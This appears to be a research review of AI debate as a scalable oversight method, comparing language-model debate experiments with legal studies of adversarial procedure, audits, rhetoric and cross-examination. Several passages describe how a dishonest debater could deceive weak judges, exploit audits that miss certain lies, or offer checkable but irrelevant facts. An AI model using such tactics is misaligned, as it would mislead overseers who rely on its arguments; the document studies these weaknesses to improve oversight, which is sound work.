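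A later experiment by Block and colleagues (2000) came closer to real procedure. In the adversarial version, two parties controlled what evidence came out, and a referee listened and decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were witnesses. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit him. When nobody else had any idea of this fact, the inquisitorial referee uncovered the truth more often and decided more accurately. When his opponent, "Mr. Right", had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the result reversed completely in favor of the adversarial version.

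This experiment shows that Mr. Right is a useful opponent if he has some idea where to look. In AI debate, a copy of the same model will often have such a clue, because it could have constructed the same misleading argument. If a dishonest debater hides an error that even its copy can't locate, the debate is more like the version in which only Mr. Wrong knew the fact. A judge who can ask questions might then help, although it was presumably easier for the experiment's referees to question a person about a hidden fact than it would be for a weak judge to question an AI about a complicated proof.

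*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examined cases in which the decisive fact never comes out. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of the published results, active referees decided more accurately than passive ones. The passive referees were also more inclined to divide the disputed money equally, a compromise unavailable to a debate judge who has to name a winner.

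Passive judges may also get a distorted view of the facts because each side chooses what to look for. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) varied how strongly the facts favoured one party, since this might affect what people search for and pass on. If the side with the weaker case searches harder, the judge may hear a more even dispute than the facts justify.

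*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) finds a related bias in a theoretical model. Two parties each offer the court an interpretation of the same evidence, and a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a bigger payoff if it does. The resulting decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme account. This bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows, or as the court gets better at telling which account fits the evidence. A weak judge is by definition not good at this, so the bias could be large in AI debates where the verdict is a number.

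Neutral investigators usually know less than the parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with one that averages a neutral sample, and finds that neither is always better.

Guerra and colleagues' model suggests how much checking by the judge might be needed. In it, the side that spends more wins, but the judge's own inquiry gives the deserving side a head start. Without a head start, the deserving side wins half the time. From their equations, a head start worth 20% of the amount in dispute raises this only to 52%, and one worth half the amount raises it to 62.5%. The gain is small because the undeserving side often spends enough to overcome the head start. The model is pessimistic because it assumes that spending decides cases, but it illustrates how a slight advantage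 from being right can disappear when the other side puts in more effort.

### Fines and audits in AI debate

Courts can punish perjury, and an expert may lose future work if a lawyer catches them lying. The nearest equivalent in AI debate would be to audit debates at random, like the expert investigations suggested for scoring confidence, and take reward away from any debater that had lied. Some experimenters already mark quotations that match a source exactly. This check is easy but partial, because it can't show whether a genuine quotation is misleading.

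Suppose a debater gets one point for winning and nothing for losing. On some question, it would win 40% of the time with the honest answer and 60% of the time with a lie, so lying gains it 0.2 points on average. If experts audit 5% of debates and detect 80% of the lies in those debates, they catch 4% of all lies. The penalty for a detected lie must then be at least 0.2 ÷ 0.04, or 5 points, to cancel the gain.

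| Increase in the chance of winning from a lie | Smallest effective fine, auditing 5% of debates | Smallest effective fine, auditing 1% of debates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 5 points | 25 points |
| 60 percentage points | 15 points | 75 points |

Fewer audits with larger fines deter a lie equally well on average, and they are much cheaper. Auditing 1% of 10,000 debates takes 100 investigations, while auditing 5% takes 500. But at 1%, a debater would tell an average of 125 lies for each one the auditors caught, and the judge would reward many of the others. A training signal that rare may be too noisy to learn from. Boudreau and McCubbins never checked fewer than half of the problems, so their results don't show how well rare audits work, even with people.

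Large fines also discourage honest claims if auditors punish every false statement. A debater might believe a claim is 95% likely to be true. With a 15-point fine and a 4% chance that auditors catch an error, the expected fine for making the claim is 0.05 × 0.04 × 15, or 0.03 points. The debater will leave it out unless it raises the chance of winning by more than three percentage points. This could do real damage on questions that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Fining debaters for overstating their confidence, using a proper scoring rule, would be better than fining them for every mistake.

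A fine for lying also applies only to debaters who know their claim is false. Boudreau and McCubbins's experts had seen the answer, but advocates often come to believe their own side. *The Adversarial Bias (2025)* argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal professionals interpret evidence and what they believe about a case. The threat of a perjury charge won't deter an expert witness who sincerely holds a mistaken opinion. Fining an AI debater for false statements could still help even if it never intended to deceive, because training might make it more careful about what it asserts.

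Debaters must also be free to give up a false answer. Boudreau and McCubbins let both experts choose their answers, so a fine could lead the hostile expert to agree with the friendly one. If an experimenter assigns a debater the wrong answer and doesn't let it concede, a fine punishes it for following instructions.

The hardest requirement is an audit that works on difficult questions. If auditors detect only 10% of the lies in some subject, the smallest effective fine in the first example rises from 5 points to 40. With a fine set for the average question, debaters would still gain by lying in that subject, and training could push them towards the falsehoods that auditors miss. Judges who knew about the fines might also trust debaters more, as Boudreau and McCubbins's participants seem to have done, and so believe those falsehoods more easily. Before relying on audits, researchers could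 plant lies that they know the auditors will miss and measure whether these fool judges more often when the judges have been told about the audits.

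## What judges of AI debates do when the wrong side argues well

Later researchers used more capable debaters than the students who argued over SAT problems, first people from a university team and then language models. Judges did well in the earliest of these experiments, where the debaters could quote from a text the judges had not read. Results have been much less consistent when the judges and debaters have the same information.

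### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the experiment that Irving and Askell had asked for. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not, a set-up called information asymmetry. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge knew they came from the story. The judge chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

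Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In the debates, they saw on average only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the 24 or so wrong verdicts in debates, and found that some verdicts had more than one. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a mistaken intuition, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. The researchers attributed only 8% to rhetoric and style, although style may sway a judge without leaving a sign in the transcript. They also accept that their debaters may have missed better strategies for lying.

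In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection but had language models debate.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judges in this experiment were probably better than typical judges, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best.

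Verified quotations seem to account for much of the judges' accuracy. When Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately, AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The debaters' own words helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, that side could make up a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

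Even when quotations are verified, a debater can quote one sentence and leave out the next one, which reverses its meaning. The judge then depends on the opponent to quote the missing sentence. Michael and colleagues' consultancies had no opponent, and 52% of the judges' mistakes in them came from failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

### Questions with no hidden text

A judge who can't see a text will benefit from hearing parts of it, so these experiments don't show whether debate helps with difficult reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine sets of questions. Three were about articles that only the debaters could read. The others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a strong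 model at the time, and most of the judges were weaker models.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Compared with answering alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge when the article was hidden from them, but judges did best when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, one weaker judge gained slightly from debate, another showed no clear gain, and the weakest did worse than on its own. In 2026, Carro and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain for weaker AI judges when no text was hidden, though people did improve.

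*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the proposed answer then ruled on whether the answer was correct. The table compares these debates with consultancies, in which the first model defended its answer unopposed. Gains are measured on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

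| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked the answer, without critic | Judge checked the answer, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (unclear) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (unclear) | 67% | 53% |

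The last two columns show how often, when the verdict was correct, the judge had worked through the problem instead of repeating what the debaters said. In the first three pairs the judge kept doing this after hearing a critic. In the other two it did so less, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, so they had little to offer. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, which makes it impossible to tell which mattered more, and five pairs are few. (The first gain also shrank to 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.)

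Where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The judge had therefore become better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, not just more sceptical. Further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's first statement had no measurable benefit.

Debate helped judges who checked the critic's objections for themselves, but weak judges may not be able to do this on the questions for which people most want AI debate.

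### When both sides become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters misled a judge less often. They had models write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model, which had not read the story, to choose the most convincing. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and gave each debater one rating for arguing right answers and another for wrong ones.

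The chance that debater A beats debater B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

This has the same logistic form as the earlier model of truth advantage and skill effect. When a debater faces a copy of itself, both sides are equally skilled, so the gap between its two ratings measures the truth advantage. A gap of 100 points means the true side wins 64% of the time, and 200 points means 76%. Khan and colleagues found wider gaps for more persuasive debaters. Judges were more accurate when copies of those debaters faced each other, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

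For example, suppose a story has four passages that support the true answer and two that seem to support the false one. A weak debater finds half of the passages that support its side, and a strong one finds them all. Each additional passage on one side adds 0.6 to that side's score in the logistic formula.

| Debaters | Passages for the true answer | Passages for the false answer | True side wins |
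|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| Both strong | 4 | 2 | 77% |
| Only the false side strong | 2 | 2 | 50% |

When both debaters are more skilled, the true side wins more often here because it has more passages to find. If the numbers were reversed, with two passages for the truth and four for the falsehood, the true side would win 35% of debates between weak debaters and 23% between strong ones. If skill only made debaters sound better, without helping them find more evidence, equal improvements would cancel out and accuracy would stay the same.

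Khan and colleagues' stories seem to resemble the table. When their human judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations. A stronger debater would presumably have picked better ones. But the effect may be specific to questions where something is hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues found that every debater they tested did better when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's persuasiveness.

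Consultancy is an extreme version of the table's last row, because only one side gets to speak. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports on 68 judges who assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the judges were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. The judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad. When they initially disagreed with a consultant who was right, they came round 75% of the time, but when the consultant was wrong, they still gave up their correct belief 51% of the time.

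Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. Among judges with mainstream views, 9% of debates turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, compared with 23% of consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller for sceptical judges and could be due to chance.

People's stated confidence was also more informative after debate than after consultancy. Its squared error, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

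Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happened when an AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often if an opponent argued against it than if the AI was a lone consultant, but having an opponent also made judges somewhat less accurate when the answer was right. This tradeoff is probably good for training, because a judge who approves whatever the AI already believes will reinforce its mistakes.

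### Giving one side a rhetorical device

Liu and colleagues tested the less favourable case, in which only one side becomes more persuasive. In each debate about a detective story, the two sides first set out facts from it, then accused different suspects, then replied. They could interpret the facts but not invent any. The judges read only the debate.

The researchers made one ordinary version of each debate and sixteen in which one side used a rhetorical device:

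- *Anchoring*: the side kept returning to the facts in its opening statement and built its later reasoning around them.
- *Fallacy*: it relied on a particular kind of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon*: it used legal or forensic language to sound more authoritative.
- *Verbosity*: it used many more words and added a further supporting reason.

Each device appeared twice on the side accusing the culprit and twice on the side accusing the innocent suspect. With four stories, this made 68 debates. The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

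The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, 69% of judges chose the first speaker when the first speaker had the device, and 52% did when the second speaker had it. The 8.6 points are half of this difference of about 17 points.

No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only 72 to 76 people saw each device, too few to detect effects of this size reliably or to rank the devices. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer side had an additional reason.

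The ordinary debates complicate the result further, because the first speaker won 71% of the verdicts in them, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a device and 50% when the second speaker did. In the raw figures, the devices helped only the second speaker, but this may be chance, since only 72 people judged the ordinary debates.

Liu and colleagues first had six AI models judge each manipulated debate. They kept a debate only if the device won over at least one model and drove none away, and rewrote it otherwise. The 8.6 points therefore come from devices that had already swayed an AI judge, and jargon or extra length chosen at random would probably have less effect. This selection makes the experiment less useful for predicting the effect of ordinary rhetoric but more relevant to debaters trained to win, whose arguments would go through a similar selection.

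A second reason for caution is that the opponent's speeches replied to the original argument, not the manipulated one. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side with the device, to keep everything else constant. The experiment shows that devices can sway people who read both sides, but a real opponent might have reduced their effect by pointing out the false choice or translating the jargon into plain English.

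The most worrying result is that judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, based on the published counts. In the ordinary debates, where nobody used a device, they were right about 51% of the time. This is barely better than chance, so judges had almost no truth advantage to begin with. The researchers deliberately made the stories hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the original mystery most suspected. This meets Irving and Askell's requirement that the false answer be plausible. But nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the debates may still have helped.

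### Which side speaks first

Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was larger in the ordinary debates, 75% against 32%. At face value, speaking order mattered more than any of the devices.

However, each story had the same speaking order in all its versions, so the two in which the true side spoke first may simply have been easier than the other two. The stories certainly differed in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another. The first speaker won more than half the verdicts in both pairs of stories (63% and 59%), which is some support for a real effect of order, but one would need to show the same story in both orders to be confident about it.

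AI judges can instead favour the second debater. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral and political questions and a fifth judged. When the second debater could read the first one's statement before answering, the judge strongly favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. The second debater also had the last word, but so did the second speakers in Liu and colleagues' study, where human judges leaned towards the first speaker.

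Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates in which both sides wrote at once and debates in which one side answered the other. They also found that AI judges often preferred an answer because of its place in the transcript. Khan and colleagues saw the same preference in AI judges, especially weaker ones, but very little of it in human judges. Because the preference varies between judges and formats, no fixed correction, such as always letting one side go last, can be right for all of them.

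### Noticing a device and citing physical evidence

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges which side had seemed biased. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) correctly named the side with the device. Those 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

Judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. The result therefore may not show that people can protect themselves by noticing manipulation. Of the judges who read an ordinary debate, 49% also reported bias that wasn't there, not much below the 55% for manipulated debates.

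Noticing the device also did not make judges more accurate, because the devices appeared equally often on the true and the false side. Judges who correctly identified which side had used the device reached the right verdict 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Somebody who discounts a speaker for using jargon is reacting to style rather than evidence, and will reject some true accusations along with the false ones. Discounting these devices would help only if liars used them more than honest debaters did.

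The judges who felt surest of their verdicts were right less than half the time, and people who said they were familiar with the device followed it just as often as those who didn't. By contrast, Khan and colleagues' human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts in ordinary debates, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. These judges had training and verified quotations on which to base their confidence.

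The most hopeful finding is that judges who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), against 46% for those who cited anything else, such as a suspect's behaviour or opportunity. Nearly all of this difference comes from one story, about a stolen diamond necklace, in which marks in the carpet were the real clue and a colonel's large pockets were a distraction. In that story, judges who mainly cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in only 4 of 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, 63% against 76%. Hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories.

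Citing physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices. In manipulated debates, 69% of the judges who cited it chose the side with the device, compared with 62% of all judges who explained their verdict. Both sides could discuss physical evidence such as the carpet, but the side with the device could do so more persuasively.

### Debaters who believe the wrong answer

Most of these experiments assign a model to defend an answer it might reject if asked directly, which probably makes it argue less well. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer, and they had to adjust their instructions and choose more plausible wrong answers to reduce this. The models' developers had trained them to be honest, among other things, so some of the truth advantage in such experiments may come from that training.

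In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked four models moral and political questions, putting each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that the models answered consistently. The models then argued both for and against their own opinions, and all four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

Yet when another model compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it preferred those that went against the writer's beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant. A debater can evidently write better arguments for a view it rejects and still lose. Perhaps this is because the judge shared the debaters' opinions. When both debaters wrote at once, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its own beliefs played a large part. If models from different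 companies tend to agree about moral questions, a debater arguing for its own view is usually arguing for the judge's view too.

These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether belief helps judges find the truth. It does suggest a weakness in the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who believes a falsehood isn't lying, so it wouldn't face that difficulty. This situation is common. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debating model's own answer was wrong on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the question type.

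### Cheap changes to a debate

Researchers can easily swap the order of the two sides if both debaters write their statements at the same time. They can show the judge the same transcript twice, with the sides reversed the second time, as Khan and colleagues did. If the second debater answers the first, the statements no longer make sense in reverse, and the researchers have to run a new debate.

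Swapping the speaking order removes an unfair advantage, but it doesn't make judges better at recognizing which side is right. In Liu and colleagues' ordinary debates, judges were correct 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Suppose two judges with those accuracy rates read a debate in opposite orders and make independent errors. Both would be right 24% of the time, both would be wrong 17% of the time, and they would disagree 59% of the time. When they agreed, their verdict would be correct 59% of the time, compared with 54% for one judge reading in a random order. The gain is small, but disagreements are a useful warning that a verdict may have depended on the order.

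Randomizing the debaters' order may be enough for training. Kenton and colleagues found that judging every debate in both orders, which requires twice as many judgments, did not significantly improve average accuracy. A debater that can't choose its position can't learn to exploit the judge's preference for one position, so the preference only adds noise to the reward.

Word limits are even easier to impose. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and they limited each debater to about 150 words a turn. Verbosity also had the largest estimated effect on Liu and colleagues' human judges, though the estimate is uncertain. A limit prevents either side from gaining an advantage through length, but one that is too tight will hurt the side with the more complicated case, which may well be the correct side.

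Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who tends to stop early could be required to wait one more round after changing their mind. This should matter mainly for people who control the length of the debate. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges always read a complete transcript, and additional rounds made no significant difference to them.

Directing judges to evidence they can check is the most promising idea, and the least tested. Quotations had an advantage over arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which is good evidence for the idea because the researchers controlled what the judges saw. Liu and colleagues' 77% is much weaker evidence, since the judges chose what to rely on. A simple version would show the judge the verified quotations from both sides before any argument and ask for a provisional verdict. If the arguments then changed the verdict, the judge would have to name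 the quotation or step of reasoning responsible.

To test this properly, researchers would need to assign the procedure to judges at random, let the debaters adapt to it, and include questions on which the most striking checkable evidence points to the wrong answer. If judges learn to trust whatever they can check, a dishonest debater's best strategy is to offer true facts that are easy to check but irrelevant, like the size of the colonel's pockets.

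## Cross-examination and opposing experts

AI debate relies on an opponent's reply to expose a falsehood. In court, a lawyer can respond to the other side's expert by questioning them, which is called cross-examination, or by calling a rival expert.

American courts trust cross-examination and opposing experts to counter bad science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science away from juries. It expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to deal with any that got through. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) notes that the justices have often repeated the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's description of cross-examination as the "greatest legal engine ever invented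 for the discovery of truth".

Psychologists have tested this confidence by giving mock jurors sound and flawed versions of the same research. If cross-examination or an opposing expert works, jurors should trust the flawed version less and the sound version just as much.

### Whether the opponent finds the flaw

Lawyers seem to be poor at spotting bad research. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera describes one test in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She and her colleagues gave lawyers a summary of an expert's planned testimony in a sexual harassment case. The expert had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. One version of the study was sound. Another had no control group of men who hadn't seen the material. A third had a confound, another difference between the groups that could explain the result.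 In a fourth, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the men's behaviour.

Of these lawyers, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whichever version they had read. When they described how they would cross-examine the expert, they questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed studies' designs. According to Austin, only about 5% of those who would object gave the study's validity as a reason, and half of those named the right flaw.

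Austin then asked 95 lawyers to write questions for a psychologist whose intelligence test had put a child in remedial classes. When the test gave inconsistent scores, the lawyers rated it lower but didn't write questions that would have exposed the problem. When the examiner's expectations could have biased the result, they didn't rate the test lower, but some asked about bias. This suggests that noticing a flaw and knowing how to expose it are separate skills.

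Rival experts do better. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that experts asked to testify against an expert with flawed research do identify the flaws. This is encouraging for AI debate, where the opponent usually has the same expertise as the debater, but getting the judge to recognise the flaw is harder.

### Cross-examination about flawed research

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) had students act as jurors in a sexual harassment case. The expert's study had either good or poor construct validity, meaning how well it measured what it was supposed to measure. For some jurors, a lawyer cross-examined the expert about the research methods, and for others, only about matters such as the expert's qualifications.

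The quality of the study did not affect how valid jurors thought it was, and questions about its methods did not help them judge it better. Jurors relied on simpler cues, such as whether other scientists accepted the research and whether its participants resembled the people in the case. A study of undergraduates persuaded them less than a study of workers. The choice of participants is a reasonable concern, but jurors could not judge from it whether the researchers had measured the right thing.

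Austin and Kovera (2015) got a better result with a longer cross-examination and a simpler flaw. Their expert testified about the reliability of eyewitnesses, using a study that either had a control group or lacked one. Jurors who heard detailed questions about the methods rated the sound study higher than the flawed one, while jurors who heard an attack on the expert's credentials rated both highly. The cross-examination did not change their verdicts. Austin writes in her dissertation that participants noticed the missing control group even without the detailed questions, and that the questions only strengthened its influence on their ratings. The cross-examination may therefore have reinforced a suspicion that jurors already had.

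Austin's second experiment returned to the intelligence test and varied its reliability and validity. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads five pounds too low is reliable but not valid. Detailed cross-examination did not help jurors recognise either an unreliable test or one that the examiner could have biased, whether a lawyer or a judge asked the questions.

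The most encouraging result comes from a study in which mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak research. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), a lawyer questioned both experts about matters such as their credentials. Half of the jurors also heard questions that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research, which made individual jurors more likely to reach the verdict that the stronger research supported. However, nobody similarly attacked the stronger expert's research. In an AI debate, the dishonest debater would also attack, so researchers need to know whether jurors can tell a sound criticism from a spurious one.

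### When experts contradict each other

An opposing expert can explain a flaw directly, without having to draw it out of a hostile witness. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. In different versions, the defence expert's research was sound, lacked a control group or contained a confound. Some jurors read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either criticised the research methods or gave a general opposing view.

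Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, but convictions did not depend on whether that expert addressed the methods or whether the defence expert's research was flawed. The prosecution expert's testimony made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony but no more sensitive to its quality. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) found the same pattern across three experiments with different materials.

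This is a serious problem for AI debate, because if a reply damages a sound argument as much as a flawed one, a dishonest debater gains as much from replying as an honest one. Kovera attributes the scepticism to jurors assuming that experts are hired guns and that disagreement means scientists have not reached a consensus. A debate judge who thought this way would learn nothing from the debaters' disagreement, because the rules make them disagree whatever the evidence.

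Levett and Kovera (2009) found a small exception in a sexual harassment case. When the opposing expert criticised the methods, jurors rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, but their verdicts did not reflect the difference.

A rebuttal can be useful even if it only creates doubt. *Battling to a Draw* (2025), from the American forensic statistics centre CSAFE, summarises an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett (2021) that assigned 1,716 people to different versions of a trial. Jurors tend to treat fingerprint experts as infallible, but the experiment found that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. That is enough for a defendant, who can be acquitted because of doubt, but not for a debate judge, who has no equivalent of an acquittal.

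### What separates the success from the failures

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation.

| Experiment | Flaw in the research | How jurors learned of it | Did ratings distinguish sound from flawed research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) | Measured the wrong thing | Cross-examination | No |
| Austin (2013) | Inconsistent or open to bias | Cross-examination | No |
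| Austin and Kovera (2015) | No control group | Long cross-examination | Yes |
| Levett and Kovera (2008) | No control group, or a confound | Opposing expert | No |
| Levett and Kovera (2009) | No control group | Opposing expert who criticised the methods | Yes, slightly |

A missing control group is probably the easiest of these flaws to understand. A lawyer can ask whether the researchers tested anyone who had not seen the material, and the expert has to answer yes or no. An expert can usually defend the choice of questionnaire, because whether it measures hostility towards women is a matter of judgement.

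Without help, jurors are also more likely to notice a missing control group than some other flaws. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave them sound research and research with one of three flaws. Jurors rated the sound version above the one with no control group, but not above the versions with a confound or possible experimenter bias. Other experiments suggest that this ability is uneven. In one, only people who enjoy thinking hard about problems responded to a missing control group.

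But the kind of flaw can't be the whole explanation, since an opposing expert failed to make jurors notice a missing control group in 2008. The source of the information may matter too. When an opposing expert points out that the control group is missing, jurors have to decide which of two paid witnesses to trust. They don't have to when the first expert admits it under cross-examination, because that expert has no reason to invent the problem.

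Jones and Kovera (2015) found that a visual demonstration can also make an opposing expert effective. According to the Association for Psychological Science, their expert used one to take jurors through the flaws in the other side's research and show why they undermined its conclusion. Jurors then responded to the quality of the research. The demonstration may have worked because they could follow the reasoning for themselves. AI judges likewise gained from a critic mainly when they checked its objections rather than just repeating them.

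The evidence for this explanation is limited. Kovera and her students ran most of the experiments, and the cases and materials varied. Austin also warns that her successful experiment with Kovera used undergraduates, and that psychology students have had some training in research methods. The general public may do worse. To apply the lesson, debaters should try to reduce a criticism to a question whose answer the judge can check, but this may not work for some real flaws, such as a poor choice of measure.

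### When cross-examination harms the truth

Cross-examination can discredit good evidence as well as fail to expose bad evidence. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) had students read a rape trial in which a lawyer began by attacking a witness's credibility. Austin reports that the attack reduced an expert's credibility whether the expert admitted the accusation, the expert denied it, or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same attack did not reduce the victim's credibility.

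A dishonest debater could easily use this tactic. Requiring debaters to support each accusation with a quotation or a specific error might help, as long as the judge never sees an accusation that breaks the rule. If the judge reads one and only later learns that it broke the rule, the damage may remain.

An attack on an expert can also be justified. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) tested jurors at a county courthouse with a case that depended on a forensic dentist's testimony. In some versions, a lawyer asked whether his conclusions were subjective and whether he had seen irrelevant information that might have biased him. Jurors found him less credible after such questions. They had good reason to care about subjectivity and bias, but a fall in credibility alone doesn't show that they could distinguish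 a biased expert from a careful one.

Cross-examination can also change what truthful witnesses say. Zajac and Hayne (2003) questioned five- and six-year-olds about an event staged for them, then questioned them again in the style of a cross-examination, which made their accounts less accurate. In a later experiment with the same method, nine- and ten-year-olds also became less accurate. In another, children who had visited a police station became less accurate under cross-examination whether it took place within days or eight months later.

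The questions in these experiments put pressure on children to change their answers. *Disorder in the courtroom* (2016), a review of research on child witnesses, gives real examples of such questions. One lawyer said, "It would have been pretty dark, was it?" and then suggested that the child could hardly have seen the man's face. A child may agree because an adult in authority seems to expect it. But Valentine and Maras (2011) found that cross-examination also made adult eyewitnesses less accurate, so youth is not the only reason witnesses make errors under cross-examination.

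The pressure of cross-examination can also make a witness retract a lie. In *The effects of cross examination on childrens coached reports*, researchers coached some children to accuse someone of a wrongdoing they hadn't seen and others to deny a wrongdoing they had seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in the first interview. Cross-examination was better than repeating the original questions at getting these children to tell the truth, but it also made uncoached children withdraw true accusations.

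Whether such questioning helps overall depends on how many witnesses are lying. Suppose it corrects 60% of lies and spoils 20% of true accounts (invented figures). If 10 of 100 witnesses are lying, cross-examination corrects 6 accounts and spoils 18. If 50 are lying, it corrects 30 and spoils 10. In an AI debate between a true answer and a false one, half the answers are false, so the balance is better than in a court where most witnesses are honest. But there is no net benefit if the questioning unsettles honest debaters as often as dishonest ones.

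An older experiment gives more support to pressing witnesses. Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979) showed jurors cross-examinations of eyewitnesses who had identified either the right person or the wrong one. On Austin's account, leading questions, which suggest the answer the lawyer wants, made jurors believe accurate witnesses more and inaccurate witnesses less. The jurors also became less confident that they could tell the two apart, although they seem to have become better at it.

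### Changing how experts are chosen and questioned

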